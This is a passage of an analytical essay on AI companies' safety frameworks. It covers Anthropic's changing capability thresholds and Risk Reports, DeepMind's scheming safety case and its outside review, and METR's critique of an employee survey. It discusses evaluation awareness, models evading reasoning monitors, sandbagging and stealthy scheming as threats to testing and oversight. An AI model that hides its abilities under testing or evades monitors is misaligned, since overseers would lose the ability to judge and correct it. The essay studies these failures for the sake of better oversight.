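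Anthropic loosened much of this in October 2024. It replaced predefined tests with a requirement to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It explained that predefined tests might miss emerging risks or be too cautious, and that the most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand. It also removed the 1% rule and the sixfold margin, and decided that self-copying at the level it had first considered didn't justify stronger safeguards. So Anthropic had started moving from a performance standard towards a safety case 16 months before the widely reported rewrite.

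The policy still led Anthropic to apply its third safety level for the first time, to Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, because the company could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for weapons. Eight days earlier, it had narrowed that level's security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the filters, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to it. This may well be right, but outsiders are likely to be suspicious because Anthropic made the change days before the standard first applied.

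### One threshold in detail

The threshold for automated research and development (R&D) concerns AI that does the work of AI researchers. Anthropic worries that such a model could speed up progress so much that every other dangerous ability would arrive soon afterwards. It has changed the definition repeatedly:

| Date | What counts as reaching the threshold |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | The model can significantly advance AI development |
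| March 2025 | Two levels: the model can do all the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely, or it can dramatically accelerate progress |
| February 2026 | The model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| July 2026 | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or progress has doubled, or Anthropic expects it to, plausibly because of automation and with more acceleration likely |

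To test whether a model could replace an entry-level researcher, Anthropic gave its models research tasks and set target scores. One task was to make a program run faster, and a 300-fold speedup represented about 40 hours of an expert's work. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of these tasks that the results could no longer rule out that it had reached the capability threshold. The threshold still had a defined level and consequence, but Anthropic now relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to judge whether the model had reached it. According to the system card, the safety document published with the model, none of them thought that better tools could make it a substitute for an entry-level researcher within three months.

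Under the current definition, doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient. Progress is then 9-fold (3 × 3) in one year and 81-fold (9 × 9) in two, so doubling the rate means an 81-fold gain in one year, not an 18-fold one. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve that, since twice the input may not produce twice the progress.

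Applying the threshold also requires estimating how fast progress would have been without AI's help. If AI tools doubled the pace while a chip shortage halved it, the overall pace would stay the same, and the threshold would not be met under the July wording because the trend might continue. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

On 9 November 2026, Anthropic concluded in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model had not met the threshold, though with some uncertainty. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also thought Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. On 10 November, Anthropic told prospective investors that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both of Anthropic's conclusions can be true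 because the second concerns where the research is going.

Counting expected progress makes sense, since a threshold reached only after the acceleration has happened gives no warning. But outsiders cannot repeat a forecast the way they can repeat a braking test. Zinner notes that the filing does not specify which future models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when.

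### Why Anthropic changed course

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) dropped the promise to pause. Its main stated reason was a collective action problem. If one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet. It had also come to see fixed lists of controls for future models as "overly rigid", and preferred to describe the kind of argument a developer should make.

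Williams and Freund also report that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could bring very costly safeguards or even a pause. Fixed consequences can therefore make testers less honest, particularly when they work for the company that would bear those consequences.

Many people felt that Anthropic had broken its word. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), one commenter recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company even if it later wanted to change course. Another wrote that people had relied on the promise when making career decisions. Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the post and led the work on version 3.0, replied that few of the complaints specified who had promised what. But in the post he had accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression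 that the policy was binding, while stressing that the company had always been able to revise it.

From 2024, a footnote to the old promise allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have had to press the US government for regulation. A careful reader could have known that the promise was conditional. But in version 3.0 Anthropic removed the promise altogether instead of using the exception in response to a particular competitor, so the critics have a fair complaint.

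It is harder to say whether the change made anyone less safe. Williams and Freund, who had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, disliked the change at first, then decided that an honest policy was better than a promise Anthropic would not have kept. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reporting. Mowshowitz (2026) is more hostile in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that the old levels constrained Anthropic, or at least forced it to admit when it broke its commitments. Under the new policy, Anthropic has to make a strong argument, but "they decide what is a good argument".

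### What version 3.4 keeps

The July 2026 version keeps four thresholds. For each, it sets out what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do and, separately, what Anthropic thinks every frontier developer should have to show.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommended for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significant help with known chemical or biological weapons | Keep the existing filters, access controls and security | A strong argument that individuals and small teams do not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
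| A substitute for the rare experts needed to design new ones | Extend those protections to more uses and advise governments on early detection | The same argument for well-funded groups, probably with security against state-level thieves |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Report on abilities, behaviour and monitoring | A strong argument that AI will not carry out sabotage that makes a catastrophe more likely |
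| Automated R&D | Log and analyse all critical AI development, do ambitious security research and test the models' alignment | A strong argument covering outside attackers, malicious insiders and dangerous goals in the model itself |

The right-hand column lists safety cases. A threshold under this policy mostly determines when a safety argument is due and how demanding it should be. No test result is sufficient by itself. Anthropic publishes its arguments in periodic Risk Reports.

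Anthropic continues to announce whether models have crossed its capability thresholds. In July 2026, it found that Claude Opus 5 had not crossed the automated R&D threshold. In September, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached the lower weapons threshold but not the higher one. The protections for the lower threshold were already in place, so no new decision was needed.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it is clearly ahead in developing a model that crosses the R&D threshold, it will wait until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained. If all its relevant competitors can make such arguments, it will delay until it can too. As Mowshowitz points out, neither covers the most likely situation, in which a close competitor has weaker safeguards.

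Anthropic's public safety goals still include some fixed tests. One was to find at least as many ways past its weapons filters as all the participants in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. The goal is a small performance standard with a clear comparison, but Anthropic both set it and judged whether it had met it.

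On 30 November, Anthropic also announced that it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The policy does not require a waiting period at any threshold.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind built similar frameworks. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had two levels, "High" and "Critical". Models at the High level needed adequate safeguards before release, and models at the Critical level also needed them during development. OpenAI could adjust these requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" and uses early-warning tests meant to raise an alert before a model reaches one.

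The companies do not all watch for the same dangers. Mowshowitz criticises Anthropic for dropping cyberattacks from version 3.0 of its policy when OpenAI and Google both treat them as a core test. Cyberattacks had never been a full category in Anthropic's policy, only a capability under assessment. Version 3.0 also removed radiological and nuclear weapons and made sabotage by AI a separate category. Any such list has the same limitation as a list of track tests, because a model can cause a kind of harm that no threshold covers.

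### Where the tests fall short

Even for dangers on the list, testers can try only a tiny fraction of what people might ask a general-purpose model to do. A small sample can easily miss an ability that the model shows only occasionally. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task on 2% of independent tries. Ten test runs would all fail 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82). A criminal who tried 100 times would have an 87% chance of getting at least one good answer, which they could use if they could tell it from the bad ones. The same arithmetic applies to a filter that lets through 2% of disguised requests.

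Weak elicitation can also produce a reassuring result. A model may fail because it lacks the right tools, instructions or time, and later succeed for a user who provides them. In Anthropic's standard setup, Claude Opus 4.6 stayed below the 300-fold mark on a task that involved speeding up a program. With an experimental set of supporting tools, it reached 427-fold, more than twice its standard result. Anthropic found this by trying a second setup, but a company hoping for a low score has little reason to keep trying others.

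Sometimes tests are too easy to show that a model lacks an ability. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on what the model could do. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on past trends and information from Anthropic. Reaching that conclusion from testing alone would have required harder tasks, which take skilled people a long time to write.

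The most troubling weakness is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A car can detect a test only if someone programs it to, as Volkswagen did with its diesels, but a language model can often infer from the prompt that it is being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, reported more signs of this awareness than in earlier models. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

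Anthropic looks for evaluation awareness inside the model as well as in its output. Investigators use interpretability tools, which translate some of a network's internal activity into readable form, and a judge scores each test transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readouts connect the awareness to a concrete choice the model made. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, compares the published results:

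| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

cheema's complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. A model that spots a test might act exactly as it would have anyway, or it might behave better than it does at work. The figures come from audits of behaviour, so they don't show that any model has hidden a dangerous ability. They do show that testers can no longer assume a model treats a test like ordinary use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes among the limitations of its own analysis.

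Repeating the same test would not solve this problem. Testers could disguise their scenarios as real work, or replay real work and look for differences in the model's behavior, but they would have to keep improving the disguise as models got better at recognizing tests.

### The case for thresholds

Despite these faults, thresholds are useful because a company sets them before it knows what it will have to give up to comply. By the time a model is ready for release, the company has spent heavily on it, customers are waiting and competitors may be weeks behind, and few people would write their strictest rules under those conditions. Anthropic's third safety level took a great deal of work, and knowing they would have to meet it by a certain point gave staff a reason to start early. Anthropic still counts this pressure as one of the old policy's successes.

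Outsiders can also check whether a company has crossed a stated threshold, but they can do so precisely only if the company has committed to a number. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the R&D threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from Anthropic's private figures, against a threshold of 2.

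METR could check only so much because it depended on Anthropic for the data. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers cannot repeat the calculation. A threshold based on a published test would be easier to check than one based on a company's internal rate of progress.

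A specific rule is also harder to evade than a requirement to be persuasive. In the dispute over version 3.0, for example, critics could compare the old text with the new one and identify what had been removed. If the policy had only ever required a strong argument, Anthropic could have accepted weaker arguments over the years without changing the text.

Anthropic's thresholds did not prevent it from changing its policy, and it issued five versions between February and July 2026. It needs only its own board's approval to do so, whereas governments had to agree with each other to raise the speed limit in Regulation 157. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but lets them choose the thresholds. Anthropic keeps a separate document for its legal obligations.

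A government could take over the parts of setting and testing thresholds that companies handle worst. It could set the capability threshold and the consequence of crossing it in law, and let an independent body choose the test tasks, keep them secret and replace them as models improve. It could also reward testers for getting the highest score they can from a model, whereas the developer has an incentive to get a low one.

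## Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming and its outside review

A company that finds its model below a capability threshold still has to explain why models below that threshold are safe. In 2025, Google DeepMind published such an explanation for scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. It argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, could not cause severe harm by scheming. Six outside reviewers published a detailed critique of the argument in April 2026.

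### How safety cases reached frontier AI

Joshua Clymer and three co-authors proposed safety cases for advanced AI in March 2024, citing their use in six British industries. That August, Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), a government body that tests frontier models, described its plans to work on them. In October, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explained how a safety case would relate to company policies like Anthropic's. Such a policy covers all of a company's models, while a safety case covers one system in one setting. The safety case also has to justify the policy, for instance by arguing that models below the policy's thresholds are safe enough to release.

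Buhl and colleagues expected the first safety cases to use an inability argument, in which the developer argues that the model could not cause the harm even if it tried. This is the easiest argument to make about a weak model, because the developer doesn't need to know the model's goals or how well the safeguards work. As models become more capable, developers have to argue instead that the model would not use its abilities to cause the harm, or that safeguards would stop it, which is usually called a control argument.

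### The argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro

Mary Phuong and colleagues at DeepMind set out their inability argument in May 2025, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, restate it. Simplified, it looks like this:

- Claim: the model could not cause severe harm when the company uses it internally, even if it were misaligned, meaning that it had aims its developers did not intend.
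  - Sub-claim: a misaligned model would need two abilities to cause severe harm.
    - Stealth at the level of the most skilled humans. Ordinary oversight stops everyone else, and the company will oversee the model at least as closely as it oversees its staff.
    - Basic situational awareness, meaning that the model can work out relevant facts about where and how it is running, and use them. DeepMind cites expert consensus for this.
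  - Sub-claim: Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.
    - Evidence: its results on five tests of stealth, compared with those of humans.
    - Evidence: its results on 11 tests of situational awareness.

A model would need both abilities to scheme, so DeepMind's conclusion holds if either set of tests correctly shows that one is missing. If each set had a 10% chance of misleading, and the errors were independent, both would mislead only 1% of the time. But both could mislead for the same reason, such as a model underperforming when it recognises a test. If a shared cause accounts for half of each 10%, both would mislead slightly more than 5% of the time, so the second set would roughly halve the risk of error instead of cutting it to a tenth.

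DeepMind's technical report on the models, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), describes the tests. In the stealth tests, the model must achieve a hidden goal in a simulated job without arousing suspicion. The situational awareness tests check whether the model detects and acts on something in its setup that is holding it back. The model had 50 tries at each test. It never succeeded on eight of the 11 situational awareness tests, and its best result on the other three was 42%. It rarely succeeded on three of the stealth tests, but reached about 44% and 35% on the other two, which was similar to human performance.

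By the rule of three, 50 failures in 50 tries rule out only success rates above about 6%. Barrett and colleagues noticed that the argument assumes a model either can scheme or can't, in which case this limit wouldn't matter.

### How the reviewers worked

The six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its main claim at the start and could comment on a draft near the end. Some of the reviewers had never worked on safety cases before.

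The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed for safety-critical systems. It requires "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. To avoid groupthink, each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down doubts. Two of them then went through the argument step by step, each taking one branch and criticising the other's work, and recorded their objections as "defeaters" attached to the steps they challenged. The team also weighed the evidence and wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the original conclusion doesn't follow. The reviewers were trying to refute the case, much as Leveson wants safety specialists to try to show that a system is unsafe.

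Bloomfield was one of the six reviewers, so their good opinion of Assurance 2.0 is not independent. They also report that many of the problems were evident on the first reading, before the structured analysis, at least once they had pooled their notes. With closer contact with DeepMind, they could have returned the case early and asked for the missing information. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from having a written argument and several careful readers, and less from the full method.

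### Missing definitions and limits

The safety case never defines "severe harm". In a separate paper, DeepMind had described severe harms as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society, though it said a self-driving car crash would not count. The reviewers had to define the term themselves as losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. Without a definition, whoever writes a safety case can dismiss almost any counterexample as not severe enough.

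Buhl and colleagues had shown seven months earlier that a developer could be more specific. In their sample case, the risk is unacceptable if the model has at least a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. No practical set of tests could demonstrate that a risk is below that threshold, but if DeepMind had chosen a number, readers could have seen how much of its conclusion depended on reasoning rather than test results.

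DeepMind also didn't describe the system or its setting in enough detail. "Internal deployment" could mean use within DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs products such as Android and Gmail. Nor did DeepMind make clear whether "the model" included the tools, memory and instructions it would have when deployed. The reviewers sketched a deployed system with 11 components and found that DeepMind had tested only one of them, the language model itself. A model that can't work out where it is running could still get that information from its instructions.

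DeepMind could have avoided this omission by listing the conditions of the model's internal use and limiting its claim to them. Unlike the maker of a public chatbot, a company that uses a model internally decides which teams have access, for which tasks and under whose supervision.

The case also had no proper expiry condition. DeepMind expected it to hold for immediate successors within four months, but named no measurable change that would end it sooner. The sample case from Buhl and colleagues allowed for a year of better prompts and tools and a certain amount of extra training, after which the developer would have to write a new case. Most developers aren't working to undermine their own safety cases, but DeepMind was trying to improve some of the abilities whose absence was supposed to keep the model safe, because an assistant that understands its surroundings and plans ahead is more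 useful.

### Weighing the test results

The reviewers judged the strength of the test evidence by asking whether each result was more likely if DeepMind's claim was true than if it was false. For example, a model without stealth might fail a test 95% of the time, and a stealthy model 10% of the time. A failure is then 9.5 times as likely from the model without stealth, so it is strong evidence that the model lacks stealth. But if the stealthy model deliberately fails half of its tests, it fails 55% of them in total, and the ratio drops to 1.7.

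The reviewers considered such numbers too subjective to publish and gave verbal ratings of how strongly the evidence supported each step:

| Step in the argument | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The tests measure the ability that matters | Moderate | Weak |
| The model does badly on the tests | Moderate | Moderate |
| The model lacks the ability in real use | Weak | Weak |

Nine of the 11 situational awareness tests depended on the same kind of step, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests. They found only two of the five stealth tests informative. The model did about as well as people on two of the stealth tests, which the reviewers considered weak evidence against DeepMind's claim.

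Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is the hardest objection to answer. DeepMind listed it as a limitation but did nothing to rule it out. *Gemini 2.5* does report some evidence against it. The model often failed to reason through its situation and struggled with long plans, which looks more like incompetence than pretence. An outside group that tested a later preview also thought the model was not capable enough to cause catastrophic harm by scheming. These findings make sandbagging less likely for this model, but a better schemer could fake incompetence more convincingly, so the same tests would be less informative for the models where they matter more.

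### Do accidents refute a claim about sabotage?

DeepMind based its claim that a schemer needs exceptional stealth on a comparison with human employees. It reasoned that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over a company, so an AI under similar oversight would need similar skill. The argument's diagram lists "threat modelling and examples" as the evidence, but the reviewers found neither in the paper, only a short paragraph making the comparison. They offered two counterexamples.

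Faulty software can cause disasters without anyone hiding anything. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

Knight Capital's loss, however, was less than half the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. The CrowdStrike outage probably exceeded it. The reviewers put losses in the United Kingdom alone at $2 billion or more, although the title of the article they cite says "up to £2.3bn". It is debatable whether the outage significantly harmed humanity, as DeepMind's looser definition requires.

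The bigger difficulty is that both were accidents, while DeepMind was mainly concerned with sabotage. They are still a fair objection, because they got past ordinary oversight and DeepMind's headline claim was that the model could not cause severe harm "even if it was misaligned", with no mention of scheming. The reviewers understood that DeepMind chose this broad wording deliberately, because it expected oversight to prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming.

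CrowdStrike's outage shows that a single approved change can do enormous damage, but accidents like it are weaker evidence about how much stealth a saboteur needs. Reviewers can see a change but not the motive behind it, so checks that let through a disastrous mistake might also let through deliberate sabotage. But companies approve a huge number of changes, and only the rare disasters become famous. A saboteur would have to know beforehand which change will do great damage, and might lose access after one failed attempt. The outage therefore doesn't show that someone of ordinary cunning could cause such damage on purpose.

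The reviewers mention a better example only in passing. In 2008 the French bank Société Générale lost €4.9 billion on unauthorised trades that one of its traders had concealed. The trader acted deliberately and covertly, and the loss was well above the reviewers' threshold. DeepMind could reply that the trader was exceptionally stealthy, and nobody could disprove this, because the safety case doesn't define "top human-level" stealth either.

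Even a perfect record of human oversight would not show that oversight works for AI. A model can work faster than people can check and produce more than they can read, and its copies can all share one weakness, as Waymo's cars did. DeepMind acknowledged most of these differences but did not resolve them.

### The same tests without the argument

DeepMind reported these test results in two forms, and comparing them shows what the argument added. In *Gemini 2.5*, the results support a decision about whether the model had reached a capability threshold. The model would reach it if it had enough situational awareness and stealth that DeepMind "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". DeepMind answered "No" and gave a short explanation and the scores. It ran the tests on a preview dated 25 March 2025 and applied the conclusion to versions up to 17 June.

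That report's account of these tests does not mention that DeepMind's confidence also depended on how well companies supervise their employees, and on the assumption that DeepMind would supervise its AI at least as closely. A careful reader could notice the two high stealth scores and ask whether 50 tries were enough, but would find those premises only in the safety case. Better scores would not have fixed the premises, because they concern people and procedures that the tests did not involve.

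Writing out the argument also led DeepMind to record doubts about it. The reviewers list 20 defeaters and note that DeepMind had already identified ten of them, including that commercial pressure could weaken oversight and that the human scores came from only a few people. Authors with a strong confirmation bias would probably have recorded fewer. But DeepMind did not estimate how much risk these doubts left or explain why that risk was acceptable, and still concluded that the model was "almost certainly incapable" of causing severe harm by scheming.

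DeepMind may never have meant the safety case to justify a release decision. The document that accompanied Gemini 2.5 Pro's release cites the case, but DeepMind's safety framework calls its approach to misalignment exploratory. The reviewers judged the case as if a release depended on it, and said that its gaps reflect the state of the field and are not unique to DeepMind. They also applied an extremely high standard, noting that systems able to cause severe harm typically need failure probabilities of around one in a billion, which no known method can establish by outside testing alone. No frontier model could pass on that basis, so the review is more useful for finding weak premises than for deciding whether Gemini 2.5 Pro was safe to use.

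### An inability argument that depends on oversight

An inability argument should hold regardless of the safeguards around the model. DeepMind's depends on good oversight, because without it even a model that schemes poorly might be able to do severe harm. In an August 2026 follow-up, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that DeepMind actually wrote a control case.

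The reviewers tried to reuse DeepMind's safety case for a hypothetical robotics company that wants a Gemini coding agent to write software for robots that work beside people. The company couldn't rely on the case because customers get the model but not Google's oversight. It also wanted to keep losses below $10 million, a hundredth of the reviewers' threshold for severe harm. In the end, the company gave up on approving the agent immediately and was deciding only whether to invest in better controls.

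Carmakers have long had this problem with parts from suppliers. Under ISO 26262, a supplier that doesn't know which car a part will go into states the assumptions behind its safety claims, and the carmaker has to check them. The follow-up recommends the same for frontier models. It also predicts that inability arguments will stop working for the most capable models, citing the stealth and situational awareness that an OpenAI agent showed in a 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

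### Arguing only at release

Feakins and colleagues, who study safety assurance at the University of York, criticize frontier AI safety cases more broadly. They think most of these cases argue at release that testers found nothing dangerous, and neglect what the developer did about hazards during development. They contrast this with aviation, where an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, not simply because it didn't crash in tests.

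For a model that might help someone make a weapon, the outside reviewers would start the safety case before training. The developer would record the hazard in a log and consider removing dangerous material from the training data. It would then train the model to refuse harmful requests, add safeguards for requests that still get through, and name someone responsible for accepting the remaining risk. Managers might also ask whether to build a more capable type of model at all if its reasoning would be harder to read. The developer would expand the safety case as the model developed and continue it after release.

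Feakins and colleagues also think that much of the case for using safety cases in AI relies on their reputation elsewhere. Clymer and Buhl and their co-authors pointed to nuclear power and other industries, but if AI developers leave out the methods those industries use, the success of safety cases there is little evidence of how well they will work for AI.

A partial reply is that aircraft designers know far more than AI developers about how their decisions affect safety. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that developers discover a model's capabilities after training instead of specifying them beforehand. Nobody can yet say which training decisions produce a scheming model, so a hazard log for scheming might contain many entries and few proven remedies. Buhl and colleagues also noted that some industries begin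 a safety case before building the system, and said that safety cases could inform training decisions, although their main example was release.

Developers can still act against scheming before release. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, which used a training method to reduce scheming from over 10% to under 1%. A safety case could include a result like this, along with the reasons to doubt that it carries over to real use. DeepMind's case did not address how likely the model was to have bad aims, so it did not count any work DeepMind had done to prevent them. This approach is convenient while the model is weak, but it leaves DeepMind with no other argument once the model is stronger.

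The reviewers of DeepMind's case independently reached a similar conclusion. In their third counter-case, they argue that testing the product is never enough without evidence about the organisation, such as who can veto a release, whether anyone checks the test software for errors, and whether each update triggers new tests.

### Does the format make people reason worse?

In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Greenblatt (2025), a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objects to the safety case format itself. Greenblatt expects it to have "bad epistemic effects" because it has researchers argue that a model is safe. Companies would probably carry on even if they couldn't write a good safety case, so they would be under pressure to write one that made them look good.

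Greenblatt would rather have companies publish risk reports, which collect the strongest evidence for and against danger. A report would cover incidents, broken commitments and interviews with employees, and outsiders without a financial interest would review it and any redactions. The report would not need to include a conclusion about the level of risk.

Safety engineers have had this worry before, and Haddon-Cave (2017) called the problem "paper safety". But Feakins and colleagues report that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the Nimrod inquiry's idea of "risk cases". They read Greenblatt as making a familiar criticism of badly written safety cases, since a good one is supposed to collect evidence about risks from the start of development. A reader of Redwood Research's blog doubted that calling the document a risk report would make its authors write more about extreme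 dangers.

Greenblatt discusses a more serious counterargument about the burden of proof. Evidence on these risks is likely to be sparse, and companies can avoid looking for more. The same facts could then be reported as a company's failure to show that its model is safe, which sounds like a reason to pause, or as a lack of compelling evidence of danger, which sounds like permission to continue. Greenblatt agrees that developers should bear the burden of proof, but expects an emphasis on safety cases to produce bad ones, and doubts that exposing a bad one would trigger strong action.

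DeepMind's case supports parts of both positions. The format did not prevent DeepMind from listing serious doubts, but the company reached a confident conclusion without resolving them. However, the six reviewers could identify the premise about human oversight and look for counterexamples only because DeepMind had committed to a claim. A report that reached no conclusion would have given them less to refute. Yet interviews with DeepMind's staff might have revealed how closely the company supervises its models, which the safety case assumed. Greenblatt suggests that developers could include a safety case in the risk report and let outsiders criticise it there, which would give reviewers both a definite claim and more of the facts they need to test it.

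## Anthropic's Risk Reports and their outside reviews

Since February 2026 Anthropic has published Risk Reports, which come close to the combination Greenblatt suggested. The reports state how dangerous the company thinks its models are and include structured arguments that outsiders can criticise. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has reviewed parts of both reports published so far. In May 2026 it agreed with Anthropic that one model posed very little risk of a certain kind, but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this.

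### What a Risk Report contains

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all publicly released models, plus any internal model that poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. For each type of catastrophe, Anthropic describes what its models can do, what safeguards it has and how much risk remains. It must also explain whether the benefits justify the risk, and disclose noteworthy changes or lapses in its safeguards since the last report.

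A Risk Report has the claims, arguments and evidence of a safety case, but it need not come before a model's release. Under UN Regulation 185, an authority reads a vehicle's safety case before anyone can buy the vehicle. A Risk Report covers a whole company on a given date, so a model may have been on sale for months when the report appears. Anthropic publishes a shorter analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. Its chief executive and the employee in charge of the policy approve each Risk Report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who help choose the board, must also approve it if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that other companies' models are dangerous too.

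The policy requires outside review only when a report covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and the public version omits so much that readers can't judge the conclusions. The trust can also request a review. Anthropic had not concluded that any model in its first two reports had crossed the threshold, so the requirement did not apply to those reports.

The rule on outside review may not apply to the next Risk Report either, though a cautious company would commission a review anyway. The rule refers to a model that has already crossed the threshold, whereas Anthropic's November statement that it had met the threshold, which Zinner discusses, was based on models it expects to build.

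### The argument about automated research

The first Risk Report, from February 2026, includes a short argument about Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic worried that a model able to automate research could upset the balance of power between countries, or make AI itself advance too fast to control. Slightly rearranged, its argument looks like this:

- Claim: there is only a very low risk that Opus 4.6, or any weaker model from Anthropic, will cause a catastrophe by automating research.
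  - Argument: the risk is low as long as the model is not close to doing everything that research in an important field requires.
    - Sub-claim: AI research is a good early proxy for other fields.
      - Evidence: none beyond the statement that Anthropic understands this field best.
    - Sub-claim: Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating AI research.
      - Evidence: it solved about 21 of 45 hard programming problems.
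      - Evidence: it reached or nearly reached the top score on most tasks in one internal set of research tests.
      - Evidence: it scored 0.613 on another set, where a score below 0.6 would have ruled out equivalence to an entry-level researcher.
      - Evidence: Anthropic's models had improved at a fairly steady rate over the past year, though the company had low confidence in this estimate.
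      - Evidence: in a survey of 16 technical staff, nobody believed that the model met the threshold.

Opus 4.6 had done too well on the research tests for them to support the second sub-claim, so the argument rested mainly on the survey of staff about whether better tools could make the model a substitute for an entry-level researcher within three months. Staff said the model could not manage a vague, week-long task by itself and did not know enough about the company to set priorities. They also estimated that it raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

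These comments are much more informative than the count of answers because they describe specific weaknesses that Anthropic could test for in the next model.

### Sixteen answers

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains how Anthropic arrived at "none". Five of the 16 employees had at first chosen something other than the lowest answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question, but Anthropic counted this person as a "no" because, it told METR, they had clearly been answering something else.

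The accurate result was 15 negative answers, four of them after a follow-up, and one missing answer. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone, although it received only summaries of the conversations. The follow-up was still one-sided, because nobody would have found out if some of the other 11 had misread the question in the opposite direction.

The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If the model had had a 40% chance of becoming a substitute for a junior researcher within three months, and all 16 employees had known it, they would all have chosen that answer. Anthropic could then have reported the same unanimous result and drawn the same conclusion, even though the model would not have deserved the rating "very low".

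The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Anthropic introduced the survey as one of its main inputs for ruling the threshold in or out, and put the crucial question in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see". The sample was also small, at 16 people. Even if Anthropic had picked them at random, the rule of three shows that 15 negative answers out of 15 would be compatible with about a fifth of its technical staff disagreeing.

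A larger survey might not help, because people are poor judges of how AI affects their own work. In a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when the tools had slowed them down by 19%.

METR's most important objection would hold even if the survey were perfect. A model could run every experiment and analyse every result while humans still chose the direction of research. It would not have fully automated research, but progress might speed up enormously, which was the danger Anthropic had described. In a safety case, this objection is a defeater for the inference, because the second sub-claim could be true while the main claim was false.

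### Right for the wrong reasons

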